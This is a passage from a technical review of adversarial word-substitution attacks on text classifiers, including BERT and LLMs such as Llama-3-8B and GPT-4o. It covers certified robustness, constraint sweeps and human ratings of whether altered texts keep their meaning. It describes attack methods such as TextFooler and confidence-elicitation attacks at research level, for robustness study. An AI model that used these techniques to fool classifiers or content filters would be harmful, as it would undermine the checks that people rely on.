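Suppose every overlap is 0.95 and the correct label wins by 95% to 5%, a lead of 0.90. The certificate holds with four changed words, where 2q is 0.37, but fails with 13, where 2q is 0.97. The largest budget it covers is 11 words. A text near the limit might well withstand more changes, since the formula assumes the worst possible classifier with those vote shares.

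In their experiments, Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word, so they don't report results for smaller budgets. They could still certify many texts because a word and its synonyms often have the same perturbation set. This happens when the whole group of words linked by a chain of synonyms is no bigger than the maximum set size, and swaps within such a group don't affect the votes.

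With a convolutional network on IMDB, certified accuracy was 65.58% at a maximum set size of 20 and 81.16% at 100. At 1,000, certified accuracy fell to 65.13% and clean accuracy fell to 67.54%, presumably because the random replacements were too loosely related to the original words.

The smoothed version of BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, while ordinary BERT had 20.1% accuracy under TextFooler. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and only to replacements with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in the embeddings that Ye and colleagues used. Because the method estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies, each certificate has a small chance of error, which the user sets in advance.

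Certified accuracy for the same method also varies between papers. Jia and colleagues report 74.2% for their convolutional network on IMDB, but Ye and colleagues got 79.74% when they trained and tested the method in their own set-up. The papers define the allowed words differently, though the retraining may also account for part of the gap.

### Testing every alteration at a small budget

A program can test every allowed text when the budget is small and fixed. Yang and colleagues did this for 200 randomly chosen texts per dataset, using the same kind of short candidate lists as in their attacks. They tested BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The table shows the share of texts that withstood every allowed combination of substitutions.

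| Dataset | Classifier | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BiLSTM | 64.0% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| MR | BERT | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 84.4% | 68.0% | 54.5% | – |
| IMDB | BERT | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | – |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 43.1% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| SNLI | BERT | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

These figures are exact, because the program either found an adversarial example or ruled one out. But three words are only 1.4% of an average IMDB review. At a budget of 25%, the attack by Yang and colleagues left at most 10.1% of correctly classified reviews robust. Exhaustive testing is too slow to cover the budgets in between. Certifying a single IMDB review for BERT took an average of 247 seconds at two words and 6,448 seconds, nearly two hours, at three.

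On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT has a higher clean accuracy than the BiLSTM (90.5% against 84.4%), but it does worse once an attacker may change one word, and it stays behind up to four words. Yang and colleagues found BERT more robust to random alterations on all three datasets, so its weakness on SNLI appears only against an attacker who looks for the worst alteration.

A radius can also measure distance between word vectors. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, calculate how far the vectors of chosen words can move before the prediction changes. For some IMDB reviews, they prove that replacing one word with any other word in the vocabulary would leave the prediction unchanged, so no word-similarity threshold is needed there. In general, their certified region includes points that don't correspond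 to meaningful text, so a small certified radius may underestimate how well a classifier handles real substitutions.

### What a failed attack shows

When the allowed texts can't all be tested, a failed attack doesn't rule out an adversarial example among them. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) analyses this problem for paraphrases under a sentence-similarity constraint. One encoder, the proxy, measures how close a paraphrase is to the original, while the classifier relies on a different encoder. An attacker looks for changes that barely affect the proxy but strongly affect the classifier.

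Let η be the largest distance allowed between the proxy's vectors, which have length 1, so that the cosine threshold is 1 − η²/2. For small changes, the two researchers treat both encoders as linear. If the classifier's score is a distance γ from the decision boundary and can move by at most σ per unit of proxy distance, an attacker can flip the prediction when

ησ > γ, or equivalently η > γ/σ.

In this approximation, the critical distance γ/σ is a robustness radius on the scale of sentence similarity. With γ = 0.6 and σ = 2, for example, it is 0.3, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.955. The eigenvalue in the paper's title gives an upper limit on σ² that holds for every direction in which the classifier's representation could move. In the experiments, this limit was typically 30 to 110 times the actual σ², so guarantees based on it were very weak.

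Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial sentiment, using up to 40 generated paraphrases for each of 185 sentences. At the loosest similarity limits, four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence flipped 11% of the predictions, 25 flipped 31%, and all of them together flipped 39%. The linear formula predicted that 97% of the sentences were vulnerable. The true share is at least 39%, but the researchers acknowledge that the formula predicts too many flips, so the difference between 39% and 97% doesn't measure how many vulnerable sentences the search missed. The formula was better at ranking sentences by vulnerability than at predicting the exact distance at which they would flip.

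They advise researchers to report the search procedure along with any failed attacks, and not to treat those failures as evidence of general robustness. The comparison by Yang and colleagues supports this, since nearly two thirds of the IMDB reviews that survived TextFooler's search were vulnerable under the same constraints. Attacking more texts doesn't solve the problem. If a search fails on each of 100 randomly chosen texts, its success rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, but a better search could still succeed on many of them.

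A failed search rules out more if its candidates cover the allowed set closely. In the linear approximation, if every allowed paraphrase lies within a small distance δ of a tested one, failure at a limit of η rules out a flip at any limit up to about η − 2δ. But the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which a text can change. With 32 directions, halving δ takes about four billion times as many candidates. Word substitution with a small budget is an exception, because the allowed set is finite and a program can test all of it.

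Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also call successful attacks "unambiguous evidence of vulnerability", which is too strong. A successful attack proves only that the constraints allow a text that the classifier labels differently from the original, and under loose constraints the new label may be correct.

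## Experiments that vary one constraint at a time

The definitions determine which way robust accuracy moves when a researcher loosens a constraint, but not how far. To measure how far it moves, researchers run an attack several times against the same classifier, changing one constraint and keeping the others fixed. Such a series of runs is called a sweep, and a plot of its results is called a robustness curve.

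### Budgets and candidate limits on BERT

Li and colleagues ran sweeps against BERT to choose the default budgets and candidate limit for their 2021 benchmark. They used five greedy attacks, TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. TextBugger took its candidates from GloVe. DeepWordBug misspells words instead of replacing them, so its candidate limit is the number of typos it may try per word.

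The paper gives the results only as charts, so the accuracies in this table are approximate. Each range covers all five attacks.

| Dataset | Constraint varied | Values | Accuracy under attack (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Candidate limit | 10 to 70 | 20% to 60% |
| AG News | Budget | 10% to 50% | 20% to 70% |
| IMDB | Candidate limit | 10 to 70 | Under 10% to 40% |
| IMDB | Budget | 2% to 14% | Under 10% to 60% |

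On both datasets, the budget sweeps cover a wider range of accuracies than the candidate sweeps. Part of each range comes from differences between the attacks, and part depends on which values Li and colleagues chose to try. The two budget sweeps are more alike when measured in changed words than in percentages. They run from about four to 22 words in an average AG News item, and from about four to 29 in an average IMDB review.

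Li and colleagues fixed the budget at 30% for the candidate sweep on AG News. Accuracy under attack fell as the candidate limit rose, but by less with each increase. The decline was minimal from 50 candidates onwards, so they set the limit at 50. They say they chose the IMDB limit and both budgets the same way, but they don't describe where the budget curves flatten.

The candidate sweep may not have fully isolated the candidate limit, because the benchmark's query limit rises with it by default. This probably made little difference to greedy attacks, which rarely reach the query limit.

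### Whether a plateau justifies a default

Li and colleagues wanted a candidate limit that would not weaken the attacks too much, but they knew that longer candidate lists contain more words that aren't synonyms. Stopping where the curve flattens is a reasonable compromise, since a limit of 70 would admit more doubtful words and barely strengthen the attacks. It also makes results easier to reproduce, because a team that uses 50 candidates and a team that uses 60 should get similar figures.

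A curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The source of replacements may run out of words, or the similarity filter may reject nearly everything beyond the fiftieth neighbour. In the second case, changing the similarity threshold would shift where the plateau starts.

Accuracy under attack also can't fall below zero, so a curve has to flatten once the attack succeeds on most of the texts. With the benchmark's defaults on IMDB, TextFooler reduced undefended BERT's accuracy to 10.3%, so further loosening could lower it by at most 10.3 points. The strongest defended model in the benchmark still had 45.3% accuracy, so its curve could fall much further. Li and colleagues chose the defaults using undefended BERT and then used them to compare defended models, whose curves might flatten at other values.

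A plateau is therefore good evidence that the exact value matters little for the classifier and attacks in the sweep, but weak evidence that the value is right. A constraint is meant to exclude alterations that change the correct label, and a limit of 20 candidates might do that better than a limit of 50, even though the attacks would be weaker.

### Candidate limits from different sources

Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger set of sweeps, also against BERT, in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*. They used AG News, MR and SST2, a dataset of single sentences labelled positive or negative. They attacked 500 randomly chosen texts at each point and averaged two runs. With 500 texts and a success rate near 50%, chance alone can shift a result by about four percentage points in either direction, so small bends in a curve may be noise.

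The experiments used two search methods. One ranks the words by importance before replacing any, as TextFooler does. The other, which the paper calls greedy search, was too slow for the longer AG News texts, so Zhan and colleagues ran it only on MR and SST2.

They varied the candidate limit from 10 to 80 for six sources of replacements. Three were language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT), one was the counter-fitted embeddings, and two were lexical databases, WordNet and HowNet. For BERT on AG News, raising the limit from 10 to 50 had these effects:

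| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Queries | +121% |
| Attack success rate | +19% |
| Number of words changed | −15% |
| Added grammatical errors | −5.3% |
| Increase in perplexity | −1.1% |
| Similarity to the original (USE) | +0.94% |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text, so a smaller increase suggests more natural wording. The 19% is presumably a relative change, like the other figures, so a success rate of 50% would rise to 59.5%, not 69%. Since queries more than doubled, successes per query fell by about 46%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't raise the candidate limit blindly, because the number of queries grows much faster than the benefit.

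The curves for WordNet and HowNet stayed almost flat. Zhan and colleagues suggest that these databases offer few substitutes for each word, so a higher limit adds little. Attacks that used language models or counter-fitted embeddings, which can always supply more words, were much more sensitive to the limit and succeeded more often.

By most of these measures, the altered texts got slightly better as the limit rose. This can be true even if more candidates mean lower quality, as Li and colleagues warn. With a longer list, an attack is more likely to find one replacement that flips the prediction, so it can stop after fewer changes, which keeps the encoding of the whole text closer to the original. But that replacement may still reverse the meaning, as "Dreadful" for "Perfect" does, and counting changed words wouldn't reveal that.

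### Similarity thresholds one at a time

Zhan and colleagues then fixed the candidate limit at 30 and tried minimum similarities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. They applied these thresholds to single words, using the counter-fitted embeddings, and separately to whole texts. For whole texts, they compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using vectors that depend on context.

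They measured USE similarity as a cosine, so the six values allow angles of up to about 60, 53, 46, 37, 26 and 18 degrees. TextFooler's limit of 28.6 degrees falls between the points at 0.8 and 0.9, and the threshold in TextAttack's BAE recipe, a cosine of 0.936, falls between the last two. The sweep is therefore coarse around the thresholds that several published attacks use.

Both sentence-level checks lowered the attack success rate, and USE lowered it more than BERTScore. The paper shows these results in charts but doesn't state the size of each drop. It also uses the same threshold for both checks, although a BERTScore of 0.9 may not be as strict as a USE similarity of 0.9. USE may have rejected more texts because it detects changes in meaning better, or only because it gives the same texts lower scores.

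The sentence-level checks generally made the alterations harder to notice, by the paper's measures. Some of that improvement follows from the choice of metric, because Zhan and colleagues score similarity with a version of USE, and rejecting texts with low USE similarity raises the average. But grammatical errors increased on SST2 with both search methods, and on MR with greedy search, when the USE threshold went above 0.9.

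The word-similarity threshold also lowered attack success, and it consistently led to more grammatical errors. On MR and SST2 with greedy search, it raised perplexity further, made the attacks change more words, and left the final texts less similar to the originals. This is probably because a strict threshold leaves only weak replacements, so the attack needs more of them to flip a prediction.

Two of the paper's other tests switched a rule on or off instead of varying a number:

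- Requiring replacements to have the same part of speech lowered attack success and perplexity. But it also led to more grammatical errors and, in most cases, slightly more changed words.
- Forbidding changes to stop words generally lowered attack success, and in most cases it improved perplexity, grammar and the number of changed words. The choice between three published lists of stop words made little difference.

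Zhan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how a constraint affects an attack's efficiency, its success and every aspect of text quality, not only the one it is meant to improve. Their results support this, although all of them concern BERT. They expect their conclusions to generalise to other models but don't test that.

### Sweeps on large language models

More recent sweeps include large language models (LLMs) that classify texts from written instructions, without further training on labelled examples. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B. Commercial LLMs often don't provide the probability of each label, so the attack prompts the model to state its confidence. It tries synonyms from the counter-fitted embeddings for one word at a time and keeps a change if the stated confidence falls. An attack succeeds only if the altered text has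 an angular similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.

Formento and colleagues tested on SST2, AG News and the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA. In the first sweep, they let the attack change up to five words and varied the number of candidate replacements for each word. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Candidates per word | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 8.2% | 20.7% | 20.0% | 25.9% | 32.6% |
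| AG News | 10.1% | 16.2% | 17.4% | 24.6% | 30.9% |
| StrategyQA | 12.7% | 39.1% | 52.3% | 60.0% | 61.9% |

The StrategyQA curve is nearly flat by 20 candidates, but the other two are still rising at 50, where the sweep stops. The sweep doesn't show whether this model has a plateau at 50 like the one Li and colleagues found for BERT.

When the candidate limit on AG News was raised from 10 to 50, the average number of queries rose from 44 to 132, or by 204%, and the success rate rose by 78% in relative terms. Both increases are much larger than the 121% and 19% that Zhan and colleagues report for BERT. The two experiments used different models and attacks, so the gap doesn't show that LLMs are more sensitive to the candidate limit. The cap of five words may explain part of the gap, because an attack that can change only a few words has more to gain from a better replacement for each.

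In the second sweep, the attack had ten candidates per word, and Formento and colleagues varied the largest number of words it could change.

| Words the attack may change | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 11.8% | 20.0% | 27.6% | 23.5% | 22.4% |
| AG News | 9.0% | 17.4% | 27.5% | 29.0% | 33.8% |
| StrategyQA | 23.8% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On AG News, which has the longest texts, attack success kept rising as the limit on changed words increased to 20. On StrategyQA, the results for limits of 10, 15 and 20 words are identical, including the number of queries, presumably because the questions have no more words to change. That plateau therefore doesn't measure the model's robustness to more substitutions.

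On SST2, success fell when the cap rose from 10 words to 20. If each point covers about 100 texts, as the percentages imply, success fell from 24 of 87 attacks to 19 of 85. The attack also picks the words to change at random, so a repeat run could give a different result. At this sample size, a success rate of 31% on AG News has a margin of error of about 11 points. The broad upward trend is credible, but the changes from one cap to the next are not reliable.

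Formento and colleagues kept the similarity threshold at 0.84 throughout these sweeps. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), which attacks LLM classifiers, rewrites messages such as spam and applies a threshold to an LLM's score of how similar each new version is to the original. When Llama-3-70B did the scoring, it gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs at least a 6, and never used 3, 4 or 5. Thresholds of 3, 4, 5 and 6 would therefore accept the same texts, so varying the threshold within that range would not change any classifier's measured robustness.

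Sultana and colleagues set the threshold at 6 for Llama-3-70B. They chose 7 for GPT-4o, whose scores were more stable, because it gave better altered texts. GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models date from 2024, so these experiments don't directly test the much stronger models available in 2026.

### Other budget and query sweeps

*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) applies a budget sweep to classifiers of medical research papers. It replaces 30%, 50% or 100% of the words eligible for substitution and measures the fall in micro-F1, a score that reflects both missed and wrongly assigned labels. These rates are fixed, whereas an attack stops as soon as the prediction changes. Micro-F1 fell further at each higher rate. At 30% synonym replacement, the curves for differently trained models partly overlapped, so a test at that rate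 alone would have shown little difference between them. At 50% and 100%, the models trained with masking lost clearly less than the ordinary one.

Researchers can also vary the budget when certifying robustness. *CluCERT* (2025), which uses randomized smoothing, reports an LLM's certified accuracy on SST2 and AG News for different numbers of changed words. At each budget, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can serve as lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy only if both are measured for the same classifier and the same allowed words.

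A query limit can affect the quality of altered texts as well as the success rate in hard-label attacks, which have access only to the predicted label. Formento and colleagues explain that these attacks often begin by changing many words until the label flips, then use more queries to undo or improve those changes. An attack that runs out of queries early may therefore succeed with a badly altered text.

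*LBA* (2026), a paper on hard-label attacks with few queries, reports results for an existing method, HQA-Attack, against BERT under three query limits. Under the tightest limit, HQA-Attack changed 25.2% of the words, and the altered texts had an average USE similarity of 0.76 to the originals. Under the loosest, it changed 14.4% of the words, and the average similarity was 0.87. Allowing more queries therefore made the successful texts closer to the originals, even though a query limit doesn't directly restrict changes in meaning.

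*LBA* leaves out of its comparison methods whose success rate is more than 20% below that of the others. This avoids misleading averages of text quality. A weak attack may succeed only on texts that need just one or two changes, which makes its altered texts look better than those of a stronger attack that also succeeds on harder texts. A sweep that averages text quality over successful attacks only can have the same problem, because a stricter setting leaves an easier set of successes.

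### Interactions between constraints

A sweep measures the effect of one constraint while the others stay fixed. That effect may be much larger or smaller when the other constraints are fixed at different values. The success rates in this table are invented to illustrate this.

| | Strict word threshold | Loose word threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% budget | 20% | 30% |
| 30% budget | 25% | 80% |

With the strict threshold, most words have no permitted replacement, so the attack can make little use of a larger budget. Raising the budget would add only five points, compared with 50 under the loose threshold. Someone who started from the strictest setting and loosened one constraint at a time would see gains of five and ten points. Adding both gains to the starting value would predict 35% for the loosest setting, less than half the actual 80%.

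Testing every combination would reveal such interactions, but the number of runs grows quickly. Five budgets, eight candidate limits, six word thresholds and six sentence thresholds require 25 runs if each constraint is varied separately, and 1,440 if every combination is tested.

An experiment that changes several constraints together, without testing the combinations separately, can't show which change affected the result. Formento and colleagues attacked GPT-4o on AG News, first with 20 candidates and then with a stronger version that used 50, could change up to 20 words and ranked the words by importance. The attack's success rate rose from 9.2% to 14.8%.

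### What the extra successes consist of

A sweep also doesn't show how many of the added successes are real mistakes by the classifier. Suppose loosening a threshold raises the number of successful attacks from 40 to 60 in a sample of 100 texts. If the classifier's label is now correct for 15 of the 20 new texts, only five are mistakes, but the curve would look the same if all 20 were.

To separate the two cases, a study needs a check on meaning that is independent of the constraint it varies. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use such a check for a different task, in which an LLM answers questions from a supplied document. Some of their attacks generate thousands of candidate questions, so they filter these during the search with a cosine threshold, which takes little compute. Afterwards,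 an LLM judges whether the original and altered questions entail each other, and an attack counts as successful only if they do. A classifier sweep could report attack success before and after such a check at every threshold, although the judge's mistakes would affect the results after the check.

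## Whether similarity thresholds keep the meaning of a text

Human readers can check whether altered texts keep their meaning, which a sweep does not do. Morris and colleagues collected texts altered by TextFooler in attacks on BERT and by the genetic attack in attacks on an older type of network. They showed crowd workers each altered text beside its original, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. The workers answered on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). For each attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples.

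When readers rated whether the attacks had kept the meaning of the original texts, TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. Both averages are well below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose, at which readers on average at least agree that the meaning is the same. TextFooler averaged 3.41 on IMDB, 3.37 on MR and 3.05 on Yelp. In one MR sentence, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its prediction from positive to negative, and many human readers might also judge the new sentence to be negative.

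The genetic attack scored lower than TextFooler even though its word-similarity threshold is stricter. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler benefited from its Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) check, which the genetic attack lacks. The workers also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Typically, only about five of the ten chose the same answer for a given text.

In a separate test, workers saw a mix of original and altered MR sentences and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They identified 57% of TextFooler's sentences and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of the altered sentences therefore looked natural, but they could still differ in meaning from the originals.

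### How the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 came about

Morris and colleagues then used ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler:

1. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embeddings, in steps of 0.02, and used the average ratings to set the word threshold at 0.9.
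2. With the word threshold fixed at 0.9, they ran the attack with sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 altered texts per threshold. At 0.98, workers on average agreed that the texts kept their meaning.

The sentence threshold of 0.98 applies to scores from a version of BERT trained to judge sentence similarity. These ratings don't cover the use of that threshold with USE.

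The word ratings are also limited because workers saw the pairs without a sentence around them. The sentence thresholds were tested only with a word threshold of 0.9, so the ratings don't show that a sentence threshold of 0.98 would be strict enough with a looser word threshold.

With both thresholds and a grammar checker in place, the average rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 4.18 on MR and 3.94 on Yelp, just below the bar. Workers' accuracy at spotting altered MR sentences fell to 58.8%. The attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

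### Ratings of single swaps

A reader who compares two long reviews may miss a bad substitution, so Hauser and colleagues asked workers about one substitution at a time. For each of four attacks on BERT, they collected 100 pairs of original and replacement words to show without context, and another 100 to show within an 11-word stretch of the text. Ten workers rated each pair without context and five rated each pair with it, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 means "Somewhat Agree" that the change preserves the meaning and 6 means "Agree".

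| Attack | Average without context | Average in context | Rated above 5 without context | Rated above 5 in context | Rated above 6 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% | 2% |

TextFooler did best, but readers accepted only 24% of its swaps in context. With 100 swaps per attack, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way.

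BAE did worst, although its sentence-similarity threshold is the strictest of the four. Like BERT-Attack, it takes its candidates from BERT's predictions and has no word-similarity threshold. The sentence threshold did little to compensate for unsuitable candidates.

PWWS's word swaps scored almost as well as TextFooler's when workers saw only the original word and its replacement, but much worse when they saw the swap in a sentence. Context matters because a WordNet synonym for one sense of a word may be wrong for the sense used in the text.

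### From one swap to a whole attack

An attack usually changes several words, and one bad swap can spoil the text. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. If p is the share of valid swaps and the swaps are independent of each other, an attack with i swaps is valid with probability pⁱ. To estimate the share of valid attacks overall, they weight this by how often attacks change i words:

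P(valid attack) ≈ Σ P(i swaps) · pⁱ, summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

With a cutoff of 5 on the seven-point scale, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Their headline figure, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning, comes from these four estimates.

The table shows how quickly the probability falls for TextFooler, where p is 0.24. The last column is for a hypothetical better attack in which readers accept 90% of the swaps.

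| Words changed | Valid attacks if p = 0.24 | Valid attacks if p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 90% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 81% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.33% | 66% |
| 13 | Less than 0.000001% | 25% |

The perturbation budget and the quality of the swaps therefore have to be judged together. An attack that uses its full budget on a 44-word news item changes four words under a 10% budget and 13 under a 30% budget. For half of such attacks to be valid, readers would have to accept 84% of swaps when four words change and 95% when 13 do.

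TextFooler often stops before changing that many words, and its short attacks account for most of the 4%. When Hauser and colleagues ran it on their training texts, 11% of the successful attacks on AG News and 26% of those on Yelp changed only one or two words. Even if all of these changed one word and the others changed exactly three, the formula would give 3.9% for AG News and 7.3% for Yelp. Attacks that change three or more words would contribute only about one percentage point to each figure.

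By this formula, a stricter word threshold doesn't necessarily raise the share of valid attacks. It should raise p, but it can also force the attack to change more words, as Zhan and colleagues found on MR and SST2 with greedy search. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the number of swaps rises from two to three, the share of valid attacks falls from 25% to 22%.

### Testing the independence assumption

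Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that swaps in the same text aren't independent, but they expect the true share of valid attacks to be even lower than their estimate. One reason is that most attacks choose the final swap to keep the text as similar as possible to the original, so it tends to be milder than the others. Suppose readers have a 15% chance of accepting each of the first two swaps and a 42% chance of accepting the third. The chance that all three are acceptable is 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.42 = 0.9%, but the formula uses the 24% average for every swap and gives 0.24³ = 1.4%. They also think readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each change is acceptable by itself.

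The argument about final swaps reverses for attacks that change one word, because their only swap is the final one. If final swaps are better than average, readers would accept more than 24% of these attacks. Since short attacks make up most of the estimate, this could outweigh the effect on longer ones.

Differences between texts also make the formula underestimate the share of valid attacks. In an extreme case, 24% of the attacked texts might contain only good swaps and the rest only bad ones. The share of good swaps would still be 24%, so the formula would give 0.33% for four-word attacks, but 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. Real texts fall between this extreme and full independence, because some words have many good synonyms and others have none.

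Ratings of whole texts avoid the assumption. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) attacked versions of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on four datasets. Five annotators, all native English speakers or certified at the highest level of English, compared 100 successful adversarial examples per dataset with the originals. They rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that the two texts had a similar meaning, and pairs with an average of at least 2.5 counted as similar.

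For TextFooler with its usual USE check, what the paper calls the real attack success rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of examples that pass.

| Dataset | Attack success rate | Share judged similar in meaning | Real attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (Rotten Tomatoes) | 96.4% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% |
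| Yelp | 90.5% | 8% | 7.2% |

With p = 0.24, the formula can't give more than 24% for any dataset, even if every attack changes only one word. The annotators accepted more than that on three of the four datasets. On Yelp, TextFooler changed 10.6% of the words, or about 16 words in a review of 150. The formula gives practically zero for an attack of that size, but the annotators accepted 8% of the reviews. Some of the accepted reviews may have had far fewer changes.

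These results make the 4% estimate look too low for short texts, but they don't show whether the independence assumption is the reason, because Herel and colleagues used other datasets, another classifier and a more lenient test. The results also support the broader point about the number of swaps, since far fewer attacks kept the meaning on Yelp, where the texts are much longer. Herel and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but their own ratings imply 92% on Yelp.

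### How the question and the bar change the result

The three rating studies used different questions and different minimum passing ratings. The table converts each minimum to a common scale, where 0 is the lowest possible rating and 1 is the highest.

| Study | What readers rated | Rating scale | Bar | Bar on a scale of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Whole texts | 1 to 5 | 4 | 0.75 |
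| Hauser and colleagues | Single swaps | 1 to 7 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Herel and colleagues | Whole texts | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

Herel and colleagues set their cutoff at the midpoint of their scale, which would be 3 on the five-point scale. TextFooler's average of 3.28 would pass that cutoff but not the cutoff of 4. Findings on how often attacks preserve meaning therefore differ partly because studies use different cutoffs.

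The wording of the question put to annotators can also affect their ratings. Morris and colleagues object to asking how "similar" two texts are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. A ready-made questionnaire on the crowd-work platform they used has this wording. By their reasoning, it would favour word-substitution attacks, which leave most of a text unchanged. Herel and colleagues asked about "similar meaning" and told annotators to ignore typos and grammatical slips, which may have made the ratings more generous.

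People can misunderstand even a direct question about meaning. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because they judged whether both words fit the same context. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining the difference and included test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to screen out careless workers. Morris and colleagues used no such test pairs, though they say they would in future.

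### What the strict thresholds reject

Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also reject many acceptable substitutions. They grouped the substitutions that workers had seen in context by similarity score and calculated the share of valid ones in each group. The share rose with similarity, so the scores carry information about meaning. But no single score separated valid substitutions from invalid ones, and workers accepted some substitutions with scores well below both thresholds.

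Setting the threshold where the average rating reaches "agree" can exclude acceptable replacements that score below it. Suppose an attack can use 100 replacements with similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and readers would accept 40 of them. The group's average rating might be too low, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude all 100, including the 40 that could reveal real mistakes by the classifier. A threshold of 0.8 would allow those 40 but also the 60 that readers would reject.

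The objection is sound for word similarity, which both teams measured in the counter-fitted embeddings. It's weaker for sentence similarity, because Hauser and colleagues compare the 0.98 threshold, which comes from the BERT encoder, with scores from USE. An acceptable swap with a USE score of 0.95 might have scored 0.98 or more on the BERT encoder.

### Why unsuitable words pass the filters

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked for the source of the bad swaps, starting with 26,600 substitutions from successful PWWS attacks on BERT with AG News texts. Only about 20% were synonyms for the sense in which the text used the word, and about 75% were synonyms for some other sense. For example, "commend" matches the sense of "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" matches a different sense. Most of the remaining swaps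 changed only the form of the word, such as the tense of a verb.

They then looked at the candidate lists of other attacks. For words that TextFooler had replaced, they took the top 30 candidates from each source and sorted them by type using WordNet. The table shows the average number of each type.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
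|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Even the counter-fitted embeddings supplied only about one right-sense synonym for every five words. The words counted as "everything else" aren't always wrong, since WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement and nobody rated these words. Readers in the study by Hauser and colleagues accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps, far more than the share of right-sense synonyms in its candidate lists. TextFooler's filters and WordNet's narrow definition of a synonym may each explain part of that gap.

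Chiang and Lee next tested whether a word-similarity threshold can separate right-sense synonyms from other words. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the threshold accepts. A perfect filter scores 1, and Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for random guessing.

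| Words to be separated from right-sense synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random frequent words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A word-similarity threshold is therefore good at removing antonyms, which counter-fitting deliberately pushes apart, and unrelated words. It is poor at removing synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, because counter-fitted embeddings give each word the same vector in every sentence, and changing the threshold can't add the missing context.

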